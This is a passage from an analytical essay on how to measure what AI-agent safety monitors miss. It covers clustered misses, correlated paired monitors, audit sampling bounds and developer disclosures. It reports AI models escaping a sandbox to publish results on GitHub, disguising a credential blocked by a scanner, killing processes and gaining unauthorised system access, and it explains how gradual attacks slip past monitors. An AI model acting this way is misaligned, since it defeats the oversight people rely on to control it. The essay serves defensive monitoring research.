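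- role, for actions outside what the user allowed;
- goal, for work on a different objective;
- evidence, for claims that nothing in the record supports.

The step's score is a weighted average of the three. If all of them exceed 0.40, the code adds a bonus, so that three moderate deviations together count for more. With all three at 0.7, for example, the average is 0.7 and the bonus is 0.125. The code then updates a running total:

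total = γ × previous total + score

The monitor raises an alarm if a single score or the total passes its threshold, or if the pattern of recent scores warrants an intervention. Unlike CUSUM, this total loses a fixed share of old evidence at every step. If γ were 0.9, evidence from twenty steps ago would keep only 12% of its weight, so harmful steps that far apart would hardly accumulate.

He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 trajectories from computer use, financial questions and queries to a medical database. In 81 of them, the agent drifted away from its task through steps that looked normal. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B describing the steps, RGE's F1 score, which combines the share of drift caught with the share of alarms that were right, was above 93% in every domain. RGE left at least 95.8% of harmless trajectories unflagged.

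Another 87 trajectories were harder. The agent appeared to stay on task but left required work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. The median F1 was 18.2%, with a range from 0 to 98.4%. RGE did best in computer use, where the screen usually shows whether a task is complete. In the other two domains, the record often lacks that information, and no way of adding up scores can supply it.

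Judges that read one step, three steps or the full record caught almost none of these harder cases. But He and colleagues had adapted these judges from general safety tests, so they differed from RGE in what they checked for as well as in their memory. The trajectories were also short, averaging 7.9 steps. The results are good evidence that comparing each step with the user's task helps, but they show little about bursts in runs of several hundred steps.

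Xu cites a result closer to that problem, from a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a harmful side task over several proposed changes to the same code. Using a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes alongside other monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. Monitors that were only given more of the history did much worse.

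### How far a second monitor helps

None of these methods removes a shared blind spot unless it adds a new question or new information. People usually suggest adding a second monitor, so that each catches what the other misses. How well that works depends on how often both miss the same things.

If two monitors each miss 26% of harmful steps and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss the same step is 0.26² + ρ × 0.26 × 0.74, the same formula used earlier for two steps. If each monitor is blind in 15% of trajectories and misses 13% of harmful steps in the rest, nearly all escapes of ten-step plans come from trajectories in which both are blind. The chance of that is 0.15² + ρ × 0.15 × 0.85, where ρ is now the correlation between their blind spots.

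| Monitors | Correlation | Both miss a given step | Ten-step plans that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 26% | 15% |
| Two | 0 | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| Two | 0.07 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Two | 0.21 | 10.8% | 4.9% |
| Two | 0.56 | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| Two | 1 | 26% | 15% |

The three middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When a leading model was paired with a small one, the correlation was only 0.07.

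These judges compared answers and didn't monitor agents, so the table shows what such correlations would mean for a pair of monitors, not how a real pair performs. Still, a correlation of 0.56 is worrying, because when one monitor is blind, the other would also be blind 63% of the time, compared with 15% if they were independent. The three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, but that ratio applies to their low error rates. At a miss rate of 26%, the same correlation gives a ratio of 2.6.

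Switching to a monitor from a different developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models and models from the same developer shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also found more shared errors among the leading models, but errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised grading models tended to err in the same places.

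The most relevant test used actual monitors, though on single programs instead of trajectories. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) had 24 open models look for deliberate backdoors in code and averaged the scores of two or three at a time. The detection measure counted only thresholds with at most 10% false alarms. On average, a pair did worse than its better member, and the loss was larger among strong monitors. When Jha chose monitors on one set of attacks and tested them on another, the best single monitor scored 0.733 and the best group of three scored 0.723.

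Low correlation was a poor guide for choosing which monitors to pair. Good monitors agree partly because they detect the same real backdoors. Bad monitors disagree because they make different mistakes, and small models may look like independent partners for this reason. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding eight other judges to the three leading models made the group more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

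Averages and majority votes can also suppress a correct alarm from a single monitor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5% correctly, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A developer who wants fewer misses should therefore consider raising an alarm whenever either of two monitors flags something. If each monitor has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate is between 5% and 10%, and it is near 10% if their false alarms are independent.

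Dubey's two detectors, an example of such a pair, often missed the same failures. The accumulating detector caught 645 of the 1,002 planted failures, and the memoryless one caught 57 of the rest. Together they missed 300, whereas independent detectors with the same miss rates would have missed about 204. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 between their misses. Dubey's AI judge was a better complement because it and the statistical monitor missed different kinds of failure. But the judge caught only 55% of failures overall, so a developer would have to know that it is good at catching the kinds the first monitor tends to miss.

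A second monitor can be a short program. Dubey wrote checks that recalculate an agent's stated total from its tool results and confirm that it made every required call. On one set of runs, they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 17%. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in those runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93% of failures with no false alarms. The checks work only where the record is enough to determine the right answer, which is rare for harmful intent.

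The best way to test a candidate second monitor is to run it on the trajectories where the first one caught little. Its average detection rate and its correlation with the first monitor are much less informative.

### Changing the question or adding information

A new prompt takes less work than a new monitor and may help more. In Jha's tests, one model's detection score ranged from 0.069 to 0.228 depending only on the prompt. The best combination of prompts scored 0.226, so combining prompts did no better than using the best single one.

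An instruction that works for one behaviour may fail on another. Xu's rule for comparing two executions worked well for leaks between customers, so Xu tried the same approach on sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. Average accuracy was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, did no better than chance. GPT-4o did better without the rule (99%) than with it (89%). Developers therefore have to test an instruction on each behaviour and with each monitor that will use it.

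A monitor that misses problems because it lacks information needs a new input. Dubey's detectors missed most corrupted content because the corruption changed the data but not the agent's behaviour. Adding measurements of the content itself, such as whether a search result was relevant to the query, raised detection from 27% to 58% over 313 episodes, without losing any of the cases caught before. The detectors still missed wrong numbers that looked plausible, because only an outside source could show that they were wrong.

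### Why one verdict on the whole trajectory doesn't settle the matter

One could object that these changes are needed only because the monitor evaluates each step separately, since a single verdict on the whole trajectory would leave no separate misses to cluster.

That is true, but a single miss then lets every harmful step through, so the escape rate equals the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor misses. A whole-trajectory monitor with a 26% miss rate would let through 26% of plans, compared with 3.4% for a step-by-step monitor with the same miss rate per step and the bursts described earlier.

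Giving the monitor more history might help with some kinds of harm, because it can then connect steps that look innocent alone. But more context isn't always better. Felicia and colleagues gave an AI judge different amounts of history on trajectories of up to 20 steps. It detected 58% of rogue agents from the current step alone, 62% with the five steps before it and 60% with everything before it. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that reading the full history solves the problem, and detection falls far more in transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens.

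A whole-trajectory verdict also comes too late to prevent harm unless the monitor gives verdicts repeatedly during the run, and misses among those repeated verdicts can still cluster.

The whole-trajectory review is better used alongside a step-by-step monitor. If the step-by-step monitor lets 3.4% of plans through and the review independently misses 26%, only 0.9% get past both. If the review misses every plan that the step-by-step monitor missed, the figure stays at 3.4%. A developer needs both monitors' verdicts on the same harmful trajectories to find out where a real pair falls between those values.

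## Checking a monitor in use and stating what it can guarantee

In a test with planted harm, the developer can count the monitor's misses, but in real use nobody knows which steps were harmful. GovAI describes how reviewers at AI companies normally read what the monitor flags, so they find hits and false alarms but almost never a harmful plan that the monitor missed entirely. To find misses, someone has to audit the activity that the monitor let through. Auditing is slow, so the choice of which trajectories to read matters a great deal.

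### Which trajectories to read

An auditor can easily find some misses in user complaints and in trajectories whose suspicion score fell just below the threshold, but neither source shows how common misses are. Users report only what they notice, and a monitor that doesn't recognise a behaviour may give it a score near zero, as GPT-4.1 mini did with 70 sandbagging transcripts. Only random sampling gives the auditor a known chance of drawing any particular miss. The sample should include trajectories that have already been flagged, because when the monitor caught only part of a plan, the auditor can see where the hits and misses fell.

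Single steps are a reasonable sample for finding commands that are dangerous on sight, but an auditor needs whole trajectories to find longer plans. Suppose the auditor has time to read 1% of all steps. If they draw whole trajectories, they have a 1% chance of reading any given plan of ten harmful steps. If they draw steps one at a time, they have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of reading at least one of its steps, but they may not recognise it, since copying a customer table looks like ordinary work to someone who hasn't seen the password search. The chance of drawing two or more steps from the same plan is only 0.4%, so the audit would yield almost no pairs of outcomes for measuring clustering.

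Long trajectories need a separate sample. If 5% of trajectories exceed 500 steps, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Finding no miss in those 15 is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as 18%, and many monitors are weakest on long trajectories. The developer can sample additional long trajectories and give them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

### What 300 trajectories without a miss show

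Suppose an auditor reads 300 random trajectories of ten steps each and finds no missed harmful step. If a share s of all trajectories contained a miss, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be (1 − s)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of s at which this chance is 5%:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

An approximation is 3 divided by the number of trajectories, so the audit supports the claim that at most about 1% of trajectories contain a missed harmful step.

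The upper bound on the share of steps that are misses depends on how strongly misses cluster within trajectories. If misses are independent, the 3,000 steps give a bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If misses always fill a whole trajectory, the audit has only 300 independent observations and the share could be as high as 1%, so a bound of 0.1% would be ten times too low. With a within-trajectory correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the bound is roughly 0.55%.

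The bound for trajectories needs no such correction, because it requires only that trajectories are independent of each other, however misses cluster within them. That assumption can fail too, for example if a faulty update weakened the monitor for a week and the sample contains many trajectories from that week. The share of trajectories that contain a miss can also be much higher than the share of steps that are misses. If every step has an independent 0.1% chance of being a miss, about 1% of ten-step trajectories contain one.

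However, the 1% is a share of all trajectories, most of which are harmless, so it does little to limit the escape rate, which is a share of harmful plans. Suppose agents produce 100,000 trajectories in a month, and reviewers find 50 harmful plans by following the monitor's flags. With a 1% bound, about 1,000 more could have escaped, so the escape rate could be as high as 95%. To show that it is below 10%, the developer would have to rule out six or more escapes by reading about 39,000 of the trajectories and finding no escapes. At 28 minutes each, the pace of the team that labelled 184 failed runs, that would take about 18,000 hours, compared with 140 hours for the sample of 300.

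An audit of ordinary use therefore can't replace a test with planted plans. If each of the 300 trajectories contained a planted plan of ten harmful steps and none escaped, the same calculation would put an upper bound of about 1% on the escape rate itself for plans of that kind. The audit is useful for finding kinds of harm that the developer didn't think to plant.

Auditors miss things too. If they recognise 70% of the monitor's misses that they read, the 1% bound rises to 1.4%. If they recognise only about 17%, the rate at which human testers in Anthropic's study blocked dangerous commands early in a session, it rises to 5.8%. An auditor with time to read should do much better than a tester busy with another task. The developer can measure an auditor's detection rate by adding known harmful trajectories to the audit sample without telling the auditor. An AI auditor built on the same model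 as the monitor is a poor choice because it is likely to miss the same things.

### What to do after finding a miss

When misses cluster, one miss is a good guide to where others are. With the invented values used earlier, the chance that the monitor also missed another harmful step is:

| Where the other harmful step is | Bursts | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step away | 61% | 63% |
| 5 steps away | 49% | 63% |
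| 20 steps away | 31% | 63% |
| In a random other trajectory | 26% | 26% |

Under the burst model, most of the extra risk lies within about twenty steps on either side of a miss. Under the shared blind spot model, the extra risk extends over the whole trajectory, so the auditor should read all of it and then look for other trajectories that share the likely cause, such as the same opening request, the same type of behaviour or the same missing input.

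The developer has to keep the results of this search separate from the random sample. If the sample contained one trajectory with a miss in 300, and the search then found 12 more in 40 similar trajectories, pooling them would give a rate of 3.8%, compared with 0.3% from the random sample alone. The 12 can help the developer repair the monitor, but they can't be used to estimate the overall rate, because the 40 trajectories were chosen for their resemblance to a known miss.

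Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search that grew in this way. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that the first search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. This was a gap in coverage rather than a monitor's miss, but Anthropic responded as it should to a miss, by widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

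All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Searching for that shared condition was far more efficient than sampling at random. A random sample of the larger collection would have needed more than 76 million transcripts to have an even chance of including one of the four.

The wider scan found all four incidents again, which is reassuring but limited evidence about what else it might have missed. Even if the four incidents were independent, a scan that misses half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Because they had a common cause, they count as fewer than four separate tests.

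### What OpenAI has disclosed

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions to finish a task, but no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. The monitor had also flagged everything that employees reported independently. This is a useful minimum check, but employees mostly report what is easy to see, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor misses subtle behaviour.

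The 99.9% figure measures coverage, and it depends on which traffic is counted. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, later estimated that 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). Coverage can matter more than the miss rate. If a monitor misses 1% of the harmful plans it checks and covers 94% of the traffic, about 7% of all harmful plans go unflagged, assuming they are equally common in the uncovered traffic. At 75% coverage, about 26% go unflagged.

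In its July 2026 account of its long-running model, OpenAI explains why it began to monitor whole trajectories. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked a login credential, and the model disguised the credential and carried on. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

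To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a replay of fixed transcripts would give. OpenAI notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model's behaviour rather than the monitor, especially since OpenAI had also retrained the model to remember its instructions better.

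One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out and did no damage. OpenAI doesn't explain how it rated the severity of each miss, but if it considered the outcome, the rating for this one partly reflects luck. Rating misses one at a time also fits poorly with the account's argument that acceptable-looking steps can add up to an unacceptable result. Several low-severity misses in one trajectory could matter more than the same number spread over different trajectories.

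The account gives neither the number of replayed cases nor the number of misses, so a reader can't calculate a miss rate. Sample size matters because even if the replay had contained 20 independent serious actions and the monitor had caught them all, the true miss rate for serious actions could still be as high as 14%. The account also doesn't give the order of hits and misses within a case.

OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the monitoring in more detail, dividing it into four layers. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which read the agent's activations. Layer 1 is a language model that reviews activity, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current internal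 traffic.

If a monitoring layer passes on only what it finds suspicious, later layers can't catch what it misses. Suppose the first layer catches 90% of harmful plans and the second catches 90% of those it receives. Together they catch 81%, fewer than either would alone, though probably with fewer false alarms. The developer can measure the first layer's misses by also passing on a random sample of what it didn't flag. With 100,000 unflagged trajectories and a 1% sample, the second layer would read 1,000. If it found no harm, the developer could conclude with about 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the unflagged trajectories contain harm the second layer can recognise. A 1% sample is mainly useful for measurement, because it would rarely include a particular harmful plan in time to stop it. It also can't reveal types of harm that both layers miss.

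In September 2026, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help other developers build tests, but they can cover only behaviour that somebody found. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from early December 2026, treats monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and discusses the shortcomings of each.

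A developer could disclose the order of misses without releasing any confidential transcripts. For each test case, it would publish every hit and miss with its step number, along with the trajectory's length and the type of harm. Outside researchers could then run the shuffle test and compare totals between trajectories. No developer appears to have done this yet.

### How outside bodies assess monitoring

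The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regards monitors as a core way to stop agents before they cause harm, but it is worried about how long they will work. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. While testing new models before release, they tracked the properties that make this possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. An escape rate measured on one agent may therefore understate the escape rate of its successor, even if nobody changes the monitor.

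A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how the test attacks were generated. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes a monitor that missed almost no attacks generated in one way and nearly a quarter of those generated in another. Developers can't yet show that synthetic attacks resemble what harmful agents would do in real use, which the institute calls a difficult, unsolved problem. A confidence interval covers only the chance variation from sampling test cases of the same kind, so it doesn't include this uncertainty.

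Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check specific claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims about monitors. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of AI, that they would detect a rogue deployment inside the company, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The post leaves out sandboxes and other means of containment because it focuses on whether anyone would notice and disclose an agent's attempt to subvert its monitor.

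Separating these claims helps because evidence for one doesn't establish another. A monitor with high coverage may still miss a lot in the sessions it reads, and a low miss rate applies only to those sessions. An escape rate would quantify the second claim. Evaluators inside the company could also see the rows of verdicts that outsiders lack.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is likely to be mitigated. An appendix describes the company's internal monitoring, the evaluations of it and its limitations. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

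METR describes the review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities matters for monitoring because limited capabilities keep risk low only temporarily. The report lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. As models become more capable, the argument for low risk will have to rely more on safeguards, and developers will need firmer evidence of what their monitors miss.

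### A specimen claim

To support a safety argument, a claim about the monitor should give the escape rate for plans of a stated length. Saying that the monitor catches 74% of harmful steps is too vague, because the escape rate for ten-step plans could then be about one in a million or 26%, depending on how the misses cluster.

The developer should also report the spacing of the harmful steps, the length of the trajectories, the kind of harm, how it generated the test cases, and the versions of the agent and the monitor. A change in any of these could change the result.

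The last requirement is to state any assumption about how misses within a trajectory are related. A measured escape rate for ten harmful steps needs no such assumption. It is also an upper limit for longer plans that begin the same way, since a twenty-step plan can escape only if the monitor misses the first ten steps. Any lower figure for the longer plan depends on a model of how misses cluster, so the developer should give that figure under more than one model.

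With invented numbers, the claim could read:

> Version 4 of the monitor misses every harmful step in an estimated 3.3% of data-theft plans with ten harmful steps (at most 5.6%, with 95% confidence). This applies to coding trajectories of 200 to 400 steps in which the harmful steps are consecutive. In tests in November 2026, the monitor missed every harmful step in 10 of 300 such plans, which a language model wrote, each for a different task. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless steps. The estimate assumes that results from different trajectories are independent, but assumes nothing about misses within a trajectory. For twenty harmful steps, which the tests did not include, the estimate is 0.5% if misses come only in bursts and 2% if the miss rate varies smoothly between trajectories but stays fixed within each one. The claim does not cover widely spaced steps, longer trajectories, other kinds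 of harm, newer agents or sessions that the monitor does not read.
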